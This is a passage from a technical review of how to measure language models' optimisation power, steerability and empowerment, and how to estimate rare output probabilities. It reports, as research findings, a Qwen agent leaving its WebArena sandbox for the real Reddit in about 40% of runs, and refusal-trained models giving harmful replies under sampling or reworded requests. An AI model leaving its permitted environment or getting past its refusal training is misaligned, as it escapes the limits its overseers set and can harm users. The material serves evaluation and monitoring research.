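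They split the steering error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects, which they call orthogonality, are the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total movement. Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, and the rewrite is 0.3 harder to read and 0.4 more formal. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41, the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the side effects are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

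Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing each attribute's level at random. Larger models tended to be better calibrated, but their side effects remained severe, with a median of 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B. That model's median error was 0.404 when it was asked to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 for opposite directions. More detailed prompts did not solve the problem. In a simpler test with two attributes, RL cut the average error of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.300 to 0.119, but average side effects went from 0.147 to 0.160.

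Optimisation power doesn't measure side effects unless the preference ordering includes them. If the goal is only to make a text harder to read, a rewrite that also turns it into a legal contract can get the highest score.

Using the source text as the reference doesn't show what the model would have done with a different request. If a model makes everything it rewrites more formal, the measure counts this as a side effect of each particular request. Copying the source unchanged also scores as having no side effects, and Llama-3.1-8B did this in 13% of cases before RL.

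Chang and colleagues included a prompt with no stated direction as a rough upper limit on the error. The longer version, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), gives the example of asking the model to make a text "higher-quality". This is a prompt baseline with the goal removed, and it would show how far and in which direction the model tends to move a text by default.

### When people do the steering

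Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, used yet another reference point, the best output that the model is capable of producing. They divide the shortfall in a user's results into two gaps:

best possible − obtained = (best possible − best producible) + (best producible − obtained).

The first term on the right is the producibility gap, which depends on what the model can make at all. The second is the steerability gap, which depends on whether the user can get the model to make it. If opening the requested door is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0, the 90% system in the door game has an average steerability gap of 0.1. If the system could never write the command for door 8, a request for that door would have a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 0.

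The experiments isolated the second gap by asking people to get a model to reproduce one of its own outputs. The main study used ten image generators, 277 participants and 554 goal images, with five attempts per image. Other people judged the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time, and judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a smaller study, people tried to get five language models to reproduce headlines without using words from the goal headline. Their last attempt was closer to the goal than their first 47% of the time.

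Part of the improvement was luck, because the best of several attempts usually beats the first even if nobody learns anything. To measure this, Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite people's first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the images. These blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement with as many attempts as people had, and 87% with 20 attempts. The first prompt already described the goal, so this baseline leaves out only what people gained by looking at the goal and the results as they revised.

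As Vafa and colleagues point out, a model that can produce only one output has no steerability gap, although it is useless for most purposes. In the door game, a model that always opens door 7 would be perfectly steerable by their measure, because door 7 is the only goal they would test it on. If the goal were drawn at random from all eight doors, its score would be zero.

### Steering a model and steering by a model

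These three studies measure how well someone can control a model's output, whereas optimisation power is usually meant to measure how well a model can control what happens. The two are easy to confuse in the door game because the right text immediately opens the right door.

Suppose a wiring fault makes every command open a random door. The model still writes the requested command in 90% of runs, with its errors spread evenly. The instruction and the command therefore still share 2.25 bits of information, but the instruction and the door share none. The user controls the model as well as before, but the model's command no longer affects which door opens. In general, if the instruction can affect the outcome only through the reply, it can't share more information with the outcome than with the reply.

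Users' results also depend on more than the model. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues let people choose among suggested images instead of rewriting their prompts. When an RL algorithm chose how much the suggestions varied, people's results improved more than twice as much from the first attempt to the last as they did with written prompts. The image generator was the same in both cases, so the poor results with written prompts did not show what it could achieve under better control.

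Conversely, a model may control outcomes well without being steerable. A model that opens door 7 under every prompt scores 3 bits against a uniform choice of door, but zero against any of its own prompts, because the baseline opens door 7 just as reliably. A prompt baseline can't detect a goal that the model pursues regardless of its prompt. Detecting such a goal requires a baseline that doesn't share it, such as a different model or a random choice among the doors.

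## Can a system's own behaviour serve as its baseline?

A system's own behaviour under the same prompt can also serve as the baseline, so we don't have to choose an outside one. The simplest version scores each success against the system's own success rate, which measures how unusual the success was for that system rather than how skilled the system is. The system in the eight-door game opens door 7 in 90% of runs, so each success scores log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. A system that always succeeded would score zero, while one that succeeded once in 1,000 runs would score about 10 bits for that success.

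Empowerment is an agent's influence over its own future. Researchers have measured it using either everything the agent could do or only what it actually does.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures an agent's options in bits, without reference to any goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because it is good to have options.

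It treats the world as a communication channel, with actions as the input and later states as the output. Its value is the channel's capacity, the largest mutual information between actions and later states that any distribution over actions can produce. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives a formula which, in the notation used so far, is

C = max_b Σₐ b(a) Σₓ P(x|a) log₂[P(x|a)/p(x)].

As before, p(x) is the probability of outcome x averaged over the actions. Here it serves as a baseline, and nobody has to choose it because the maximisation determines b and therefore p.

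In the door game, each reply leads to exactly one outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcomes. There are nine possible outcomes, since either one of the eight doors opens or none does, and the entropy is highest when all nine are equally likely. The capacity is therefore log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) gives the general rule that capacity in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Longer replies and larger vocabularies add strings but no outcomes, so they don't change the capacity.

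If actions have uncertain effects, the maximising distribution gives more probability to the reliable ones. Suppose each command opens its own door 90% of the time and otherwise opens one of the other seven at random, while a reply with no command always leaves the doors shut. The capacity falls to 2.53 bits. Under the maximising distribution, the doors stay shut 17% of the time and each door opens about 10% of the time. If every command opened a random door, the capacity would be 1 bit, because the system could choose only whether a door opened.

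Capacity depends on what an agent can do, regardless of what it does. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the distribution that achieves the capacity differs from the one that governs the agent's behaviour. The 90% system therefore has the same 3.17 bits as a model that writes only sonnets, if both could write all the commands. Capacity is a property of the game and its interface, so we cannot use it to determine which of two language models plays better.

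### Which outcomes count as different?

The maximisation sets the probabilities, but someone still has to decide which outcomes to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state to be counted. In the door game, the capacity is 1 bit if the sensor registers only whether any door is open, and 3.17 bits if it also registers which one. If the sensor also records the text of the reply, every distinct string is a separate outcome, and the capacity for replies of up to 200 tokens is about 3,322 bits.

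This last case is the normal one in conversation, where each reply becomes part of the record that both sides respond to. To get a useful number, evaluators must decide which differences in the text to ignore. They face the same difficulty when they group strings by meaning for a uniform baseline.

Counting many outcomes as distinct can also reward influence that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can help a person in one of two ways. It can let them flip seven switches that have nothing to do with their goals, or let them reach whichever of four goals they have. With the switches, the person can flip one or do nothing at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories and a capacity of 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach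 one of four at one of three steps or reach none, which gives only 13 possible histories and a capacity of 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's capacity would therefore give them the switches, even though the other option is the helpful one.

### Effective empowerment

Capacity is also hard to compute. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing it requires a search over whole sequences of actions, and that mutual information is difficult to calculate in complicated environments even without the search. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search by using the agent's actual behaviour, and calls the result effective empowerment.

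For an agent in state s that takes action a and later reaches state s*, the basic quantity is

log₂[P(s*|s,a)/P(s*|s)].

The numerator is the probability of the later state after this action. The denominator is the probability of that same later state averaged over the actions the agent takes in state s, weighted by how often it takes each one. Effective empowerment is the average of this log-ratio over the states, actions and later states that occur.

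An agent that always does the same thing in a given state has an effective empowerment of zero. The average over its actions is just that one action, so the numerator equals the denominator and every logarithm is zero. A surgeon who always made the best possible cut would therefore score zero, even if she saved many patients. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for a person who pursues a known goal by a fixed plan.

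The result depends on whether the state includes the request. The table gives the effective empowerment of five systems in the door game, where every reply determines the outcome. In the third column, the prompt always asks for door 7. In the last column, a program draws the door at random, and the calculation leaves the request out of the state.

| Behaviour | Success over random requests | Effective empowerment, door 7 always requested | Effective empowerment, request random and left out |
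|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens the requested door | 100% | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Opens the requested door in 90% of runs, otherwise another at random | 90% | 0.75 bits | 3 bits |
| Opens a random door | 12.5% | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Always opens the door after the requested one | 0% | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Always opens door 7 | 12.5% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Neither column measures success. When the request is fixed, the random system does best and the perfect one worst. When the request is left out, both get full marks.

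Leaving the request out can also make actions that have no effect look influential. Suppose the game took two replies, a greeting and then a command, and the system used a different greeting for each requested door. The greeting would share 3 bits of information with the door that later opened, even though it didn't affect which door opened, because both depend on the hidden request.

Myers and colleagues do prove a connection with reward. They assume that the possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. A parameter β measures how strongly it prefers them. For sufficiently long horizons,

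√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward.

High effective empowerment then guarantees some reward on average over those goals, but not for any particular goal. Low effective empowerment doesn't imply low reward. The assumptions also exclude the random system in the table, because its choices don't depend on the reward.

When programmers write routine, predictable code, their actions carry little information about the future and so score low. Ellis and colleagues applied this by training a coding assistant to write the predictable stretches and stop where the text becomes hard to predict, which leaves the real decisions to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

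### Estimating effective empowerment from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026, presented at ICML) developed EELMA, a method for estimating effective empowerment from records of what language models do over many steps, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They propose using effective empowerment as a proxy for general capability when nobody has written a set of test tasks.

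EELMA converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a pretrained language model. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, and further training adjusts the embeddings to help predict what happens later. Simply counting how often each action leads to each later state fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state but count as two.

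EELMA then trains two networks using InfoNCE. The first receives a current observation and a batch of later observations, only one of which belongs with it, and learns to give that one the highest score. The second does the same but also receives the agent's action. After enough training, each score approximates the logarithm of a ratio: the later observation's probability given the current observation (and, for the second network, the action), divided by its overall probability. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels the overall probability and leaves an estimate of the log-ratio in the definition.

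Song and colleagues note that each score also contains a residual error, and that these errors may not cancel when the batch is finite or the training is imperfect. Each training objective gives a lower bound on the mutual information it targets, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. Some of their estimates for particular kinds of action are negative, although the true quantity cannot be negative.

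They tested EELMA on two games small enough for direct counting. In Gridworld, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes that blocked it in, left a route open or could be pushed aside. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. GPT-4o-mini played Gridworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, for a total of 800 recorded games. EELMA ranked the states in nearly the same order as direct counting, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its estimates of the amounts were less reliable than its rankings. In one comparison, the average for the Tower of Hanoi was 0.223 bits by EELMA and 0.295 by direct counting.

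To test how the methods handle paraphrases, Song and colleagues had a small language model reword the observations. In Gridworld, the typical error of direct counting rose to 0.302 bits, while EELMA's was 0.048. For the Tower of Hanoi, the main results give errors of 0.438 bits for counting and 0.127 for EELMA. But an appendix gives EELMA's average on reworded Tower of Hanoi observations as 0.025 bits, which is 0.27 bits below the true average. That is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127, unless the two results come from different runs or weight the states differently. Some of the rewordings were also poor, including one that listed the disks as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". So the evidence that embeddings merge paraphrases correctly is good for Gridworld but doubtful for the Tower of Hanoi.

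In these games, effective empowerment generally rose and fell with reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting agents remember three previous steps instead of none raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The agents could score well partly because their goals varied from game to game while the Gridworld observations listed only positions. Even a predictable agent therefore acts differently in the same recorded state, as in the last column of the table.

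### Web pages and tool calls

Song and colleagues also used WebArena, a set of sandboxed websites where agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all of which newer models have since replaced. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward on three of the four sites, and no clear relationship on the shopping site. The reward was discounted, so a success that took more steps earned less.

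| Site and model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit copy, GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| Reddit copy, o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| Reddit copy, GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 bits |
| Shopping, o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 bits |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 bits |

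On the Reddit copy, o3 completed the most tasks but had the lowest effective empowerment of the three models. On the shopping site, the models' ranking by effective empowerment was the reverse of their ranking by tasks completed, though their task totals differed by only a few out of 187. Song and colleagues suggest that shopping tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page.

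The fourth model, Qwen, did badly on the Reddit copy but had fairly high effective empowerment. In about 40% of its runs, it left the sandbox, mostly for the real Reddit, where it reached many different pages that were useless for its tasks.

Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had lower correlations, but with 16 points the result could easily be due to chance. The pooled figure also mixes differences between sites with differences between models, so it doesn't refute the higher correlations within sites, though each of those is based on only four models.

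In a second test, three sizes of Qwen2.5 handled customer-service requests by calling software tools. On airline requests, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, as did reward. On retail requests, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of tasks, effective empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid tool call, and each kind produced its own error message. EELMA counted these messages as different outcomes, so it scored a variety of mistakes as control.

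A more promising use is to find important moments within a run. Song and colleagues changed the shopping administration site so that agents had to find a username and password and log in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones, even though logging in earned no reward. The agent's own average behaviour is a sensible baseline here because the aim is to find which of its actions changed what could happen next. A monitor could use such scores to notice when an agent gains unexpected access.

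### Shuffling a model's replies

An earlier and much smaller experiment, from spring 2024, also compared models with their own behaviour. An independent researcher trained 20 transformers, five at each of four sizes between 18,000 and 402,000 parameters, to continue a sequence of numbers. A fixed rule determined each number from the preceding ones 98% of the time. The researcher then used RL to train the models to write every other number so that the rule's next number would fall in a target set, which contained two, four or six of the eight possible numbers.

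The researcher measured optimisation as the difference between two entropies. For the first, each model read 200 sequences and wrote a number for each, and the researcher computed the entropy of the numbers that followed. For the second, the researcher attached the number the model had written for one sequence to all the sequences and computed the entropy again, averaging over the numbers the model had written. This "split-history" comparison randomises which number goes with which sequence while preserving how often the model writes each number. The researcher averaged the results of ten repetitions.

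A model that always writes the same number scores zero, because exchanging identical replies changes nothing. But a deterministic model can score well if it adapts its number to the sequence, whereas its effective empowerment in any fully described state is zero. If s is the success rate and p is the fraction of possible numbers in the target set, the researcher predicted a score of

s ln(s/p) + (1−s) ln[(1−s)/(1−p)] nats.

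For a 75% success rate with half the numbers in the target set, the predicted minimum is 0.13 nats, or 0.19 bits. Larger models generally scored higher, and most models came close to the prediction. Some fell below it, which the researcher attributed to measurement error and to the assumption that all eight numbers would be equally likely after shuffling.

A score far above the prediction can indicate that a model has a different goal. Suppose six of the eight numbers count as successes, and a model brings about the number 2 in 85% of runs and the number 3, a failure, in the other 15%. The score predicted from its success rate is 0.03 nats, but the measured drop in entropy is 1.66 nats because the model produces only two of the eight numbers. By comparing predicted and measured scores, the researcher could distinguish models trained on one target set from models trained on another, even when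 one set contained the other.

The shuffled replies still succeeded fairly often at every model size. Part of the models' success may therefore have come from fixed habits, such as favouring numbers that usually lead to a target. A split-history score excludes the effect of these habits, although a comparison with an untrained model might include it.

### Influence or success?

Capacity, effective empowerment and the split-history score don't use a preference ordering, so a high value shows influence or a narrow range of outcomes, but not success. An interface can share a lot of information with a person's goal and never achieve that goal, like the system that always opens the next door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of an interface with swapped wires, where each of two goals produces the other's result.

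Inference in the opposite direction is safer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that reliable success at many distinct goals requires a minimum amount of mutual information between goal and result, and at least as much capacity. In the door game, if a system opens a randomly requested door 90% of the time, the mutual information between the request and the opened door must be at least 2.25 bits. It is exactly 2.25 bits when the system's errors are evenly spread. A low score can therefore rule out this kind of success, but only if the requests vary, because even a perfect system scores zero on a single fixed request.

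The measures often disagree even when every outcome is somebody's goal and nobody has swapped the wires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five goals. In just 57.8% of the environments, the state with the highest capacity was also the one where results revealed most about the person's goal.

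## How can a baseline probability be estimated when success is rare?

Most of the examples so far have assumed a value for b, the baseline probability of success. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate it. The probability of any one reply is easy to calculate, but b is the total probability of all successful replies, and there are usually far too many to list.

### Direct sampling

The simplest method is to draw replies from the baseline and count the successes. Suppose none of 10,000 replies opens door 7. If each reply has probability b of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when b is about 3/10,000. This is the 95% upper bound on b, and it corresponds to log₂(10,000/3) ≈ 11.7 bits. The data therefore support a score of at least 11.7 bits, but can't distinguish 20 bits from 500.

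Each further bit doubles the number of sampled replies needed. Supporting a claim of "at least 20 bits" takes about 3.1 million replies without a success, and supporting "at least 30 bits" takes about 3.2 billion.

A few successes make the estimate much more useful. If 10 of the 10,000 replies succeed, the 95% interval for b runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018, so the interval for the score runs from 9.1 to 11.0 bits. Because the score is logarithmic, moderate errors in b have little effect on it. Overestimating b by 10%, for example, lowers the score by only 0.14 bits.

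Small samples can easily miss what a model sometimes does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

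The probability of a single successful reply gives an upper bound on the score. If the baseline writes the bare door 7 command with probability one in a million, b is at least that large and the score is at most 19.9 bits. Combined with the lower bound from 10,000 failures, this puts the score between 11.7 and 19.9 bits. The upper bound may be loose, because the baseline may also open the door with many other replies.

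### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from a second distribution in which successes are common, then corrects for having done so. Let b(a) be the baseline probability of reply a, and q(a) its probability under the second distribution, called the proposal. Then

b = Σ b(a) = Σ q(a) × [b(a)/q(a)],

where both sums run over the successful replies. The evaluator draws replies from q, gives each success a weight of b(a)/q(a) and each failure a weight of zero, and averages the weights. The average is correct in expectation as long as q gives some probability to every successful reply that the baseline could write.

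The best possible proposal is the baseline restricted to successful replies. Every weight then equals b, so a single reply gives b exactly. But as Angell and colleagues note, sampling from this distribution is generally intractable.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the evaluator samples from the system being scored instead, although this seems convenient because the system already succeeds most of the time. In the earlier example, the system always writes the bare command, which makes up one in eight of the baseline's successes and 0.25% of all the baseline's replies. Every sampled reply has a weight of 0.0025, so the evaluator gets the same estimate every time and reports 8.64 bits, when the correct score is 5.64. The evaluator can't detect the error from the samples, because the system never writes the other successful replies.

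Now suppose the system uses those other wordings in 0.1% of its replies, in the same proportions as the baseline. The method is then correct on average, but a sample of 100 replies has a 90% chance of containing none of those wordings, in which case the estimate is again 0.0025. If exactly one reply in the sample uses one of them, that reply has a weight of 17.5 and the estimate rises to about 0.18, nine times too high.

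Noisy estimates of b tend to exaggerate optimisation power, even when they are right on average. If a method is equally likely to return half of b or one and a half times b, its score will be either 1 bit too high or 0.58 bits too low, which averages to 0.21 bits too high.

### Why long replies are harder

The weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences between the proposal and the baseline compound. Suppose that at each token the ratio is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so it averages 1. After 20 tokens, the variance of the product is 1.2, and about 120 replies give a standard error of 10%. After 200 tokens, the variance is about 2,550, and the same precision takes about 255,000 replies. After 1,000 tokens, it would take about 10¹⁹ replies.

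The typical weight is also far below the average. With 100 ratios of each kind, a 200-token reply has a weight of 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7% of the average. A few replies with very large weights raise the average, and a small sample will probably miss them.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem. A proposal distribution must make success much more common, and it must also raise the probability of all the successful replies by similar factors. Training a model to succeed does only the first reliably, because the model may learn a few easy ways to succeed and rarely use the others.

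### Rare outputs of a single token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem in which only the input was random. They drew the input tokens independently from a stated distribution, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The model then always picked the most likely next token, and the task was to estimate how often this would be a particular rare token.

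They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions. For each combination, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs to find the true frequencies. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ (about 17 to 30 bits). Each estimation method could make only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so direct sampling would almost always have returned an estimate of zero.

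Two of the four methods used importance sampling. The first, ITGIS, sampled input tokens independently but favoured those that tended to raise the model's score for the target token, using gradients to estimate the effect of each possible replacement. The second, MHIS, took a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs with a high target score. It could therefore find tokens that raise the score only in combination, such as two that must match.

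The other two methods worked without finding an input that produced the rare token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect a probability of 10⁻⁹. Gaussian Logit Difference fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then used the curve to estimate the probability that the target's score would reach the highest.

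Wu and Hilton measured errors with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, and therefore only on the error in bits. An estimate ten times too low, which exaggerates the score, has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than the bell curve, which barely improved on guessing the same constant for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, but the results varied considerably between input distributions.

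This comparison somewhat overstates how well all four methods would work in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would give an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. An evaluator with a new baseline would usually have no tokens with known probabilities to fit the formula to.

Importance sampling also fails when successes are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the study, acknowledges in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, that single-token outputs are unrealistic because a filter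 could easily block them. ARC is worried about behaviour that involves long texts or interaction with the world.

### From single tokens to whole replies

Several 2026 papers estimate the probability of a whole reply to a fixed prompt, which is what a policy or prompt baseline requires. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues the single-token work and, like that work, distinguishes random inputs from random replies.

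Angell and colleagues built a proposal distribution by steering the baseline model. They added a vector to its internal activations that pushed it towards harmful replies, then reduced the mismatch with the original model by mixing in its token probabilities or by switching back to it partway through a reply. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies.

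They also found that these probabilities depend heavily on the wording of the request. For one request, they estimated a 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ chance that Llama-3.1-8B would reply harmfully, but a 0.28 chance for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A harmful reply would score 22.9 bits with the original wording as the baseline, but only 1.8 bits with the reworded request. The 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ estimate is uncertain because the 10,000 direct samples they used as a check are too few to confirm a probability that small, but the two scores would still differ greatly if the estimate were 100 times too low.

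Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many replies at once and give each an equal share of the probability. At intervals, their method groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to succeed. It copies replies in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones, then adjusts the shares so that each group keeps its total. All the tokens come from the baseline model rather than a separate proposal, so there are no token ratios to multiply, and the estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped.

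They tested it on a small model that writes children's stories, using a prompt that led to a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, or 16.3 bits. Over 40 runs of 14,336 replies each, the best version's estimates averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 times as many replies to match that standard deviation. Sorting the replies at random made the method much worse than direct sampling.

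Direct sampling with 14,336 replies would have a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues report 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the method of Angell and colleagues on this prompt, so the steered proposal was less precise than direct sampling. This comparison covers one prompt, was run by the developers of a competing method, and uses a reference probability based on only 13 toxic stories among about a million. Still, a large gain on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

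The method of Liu and colleagues also helps when outcomes have many ranks, because measuring optimisation power then requires the tail probability at several levels. In a second test, they reused the same replies after relaxing the threshold for counting a story as toxic. At the loosest threshold, the three best versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the reference. The two competing methods, whose proposals targeted the original threshold, underestimated the probability by about 60%, which would overstate optimisation power by 1.3 bits.

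Yang and colleagues reached rarer outcomes by training a copy of the baseline model to serve as the proposal. The training makes success more common but penalises departures from the baseline at each token, and it strengthens the penalty when the weights become unstable. It can work without examples of success, but it needs a signal that shows whether replies are getting closer to success. A pass-or-fail result can't provide this signal because, in the door game for example, a sonnet and a nearly correct command both count as failures.

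They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For simple events that depended on which tokens appeared, with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. But the estimates were rough. With 128 replies per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude for events rarer than 10⁻⁷. That is 4 bits of error on a score of at least 23 bits, which is enough to distinguish 25 bits from 15 but not from 23.

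*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same kind of repeated rewriting as Karan and Du, applied to children's stories that were unusually hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, it found no successes.

None of these experiments estimates the probability of success over a long agent run, in which a model's actions alternate with responses from users or software. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations in which the probabilities of these responses cancel out of the weight, because they are the same whichever model wrote the preceding text. An evaluator has to be able to run the software or simulate the user, but doesn't need to know the probability of each response. The model's token ratios still multiply over every turn, so the variance could be even higher than for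 a single reply.

### Estimating KL divergence

KL divergence is easier to estimate than b because the evaluator doesn't need to sample rare events. The evaluator draws replies from the system and averages log₂[q(a)/b(a)], where q(a) is now the probability that the system writes reply a. The logarithm turns the product of token ratios into a sum, so the variance usually grows roughly in proportion to the reply's length instead of exponentially.

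An estimate of the divergence can be negative, although the true divergence never is. Suppose a system writes A or B with equal probability, while the baseline writes A 80% of the time and B 20%. Each reply of A contributes −0.68 bits and each reply of B contributes 1.32, so the true average is 0.32. If at least two-thirds of the sampled replies are A, the estimate is below zero.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces this noise with Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique. At each position in a sampled reply, the method uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens to compute the exact divergence between the two models' predictions, and sums the results. In the example, this gives 0.32 bits whichever letter the system writes. In longer texts some noise remains, because the earlier tokens are still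 random, but the estimate can't be negative. The extra calculation is small because the models already compute these probabilities.

One experiment used 512 prompts to compare a version of GPT-2 trained to write positive film reviews with the model before that training. Both estimators gave an average divergence of 6.76. With one reply per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain estimator and 0.11 for the new one. With ten replies, it was 0.05 for the plain estimator and 0.03 for the new one. The new estimator therefore reduces the standard deviation about as much as doubling the number of replies would.

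A popular alternative, which adds a correction term to prevent negative estimates, did much worse. It gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54 for one reply per prompt. The correction includes the ratio b(a)/q(a), which becomes very large when the baseline often produces a reply that the system almost never produces.

KL divergence can also bound b in the door game. Sorting replies into successes and failures can't increase the divergence, so the 90% system's expected optimisation power is at most 0.47 bits more than its KL divergence over strings. If that divergence is 20 bits, a success scores at most 22.7 bits, even if no baseline reply has succeeded.

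### Truncated decoding and infinite scores

Many decoding procedures discard unlikely tokens before picking one. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a chosen total, such as 95%. If the door 7 command has a probability of 2% and a single alternative has the remaining 98%, top-p sampling keeps only the alternative, so b falls to zero and the score rises from 5.64 bits to infinity.

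Sampling alone can't show whether success is rare or impossible, because either could produce 10,000 failures in a row. The KL divergence also becomes infinite if the system ever uses a token that the baseline has discarded, and Amini and colleagues assume throughout that it is finite. An evaluator who draws replies with truncation but calculates their probabilities without it gets a finite answer, but for the wrong baseline.

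One remedy is to use the model's full probabilities for the baseline. An evaluator who wants the baseline to reflect truncation can instead draw 1% of the baseline's replies from the untruncated model. A success can then score at most 6.64 bits more than it would against the untruncated model alone. However, the 1% is arbitrary, and it partly determines the score of any reply that truncation would have ruled out.

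### Grader errors

A grader that wrongly accepts some failures has the opposite effect, making the measured score too low. If it accepts 1% of failed baseline replies, the measured success rate is at least 1% however small b is, so the measured score cannot exceed log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. An outcome with a true score of 20 bits would be measured at about 6.6 bits. Drawing more replies makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error.

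Missed successes matter much less, since a grader that rejects half of the baseline's successes raises the score by only 1 bit. To measure 20 bits, an evaluator therefore needs a grader that wrongly accepts far fewer than one failure in a million, even if it also rejects some successes.

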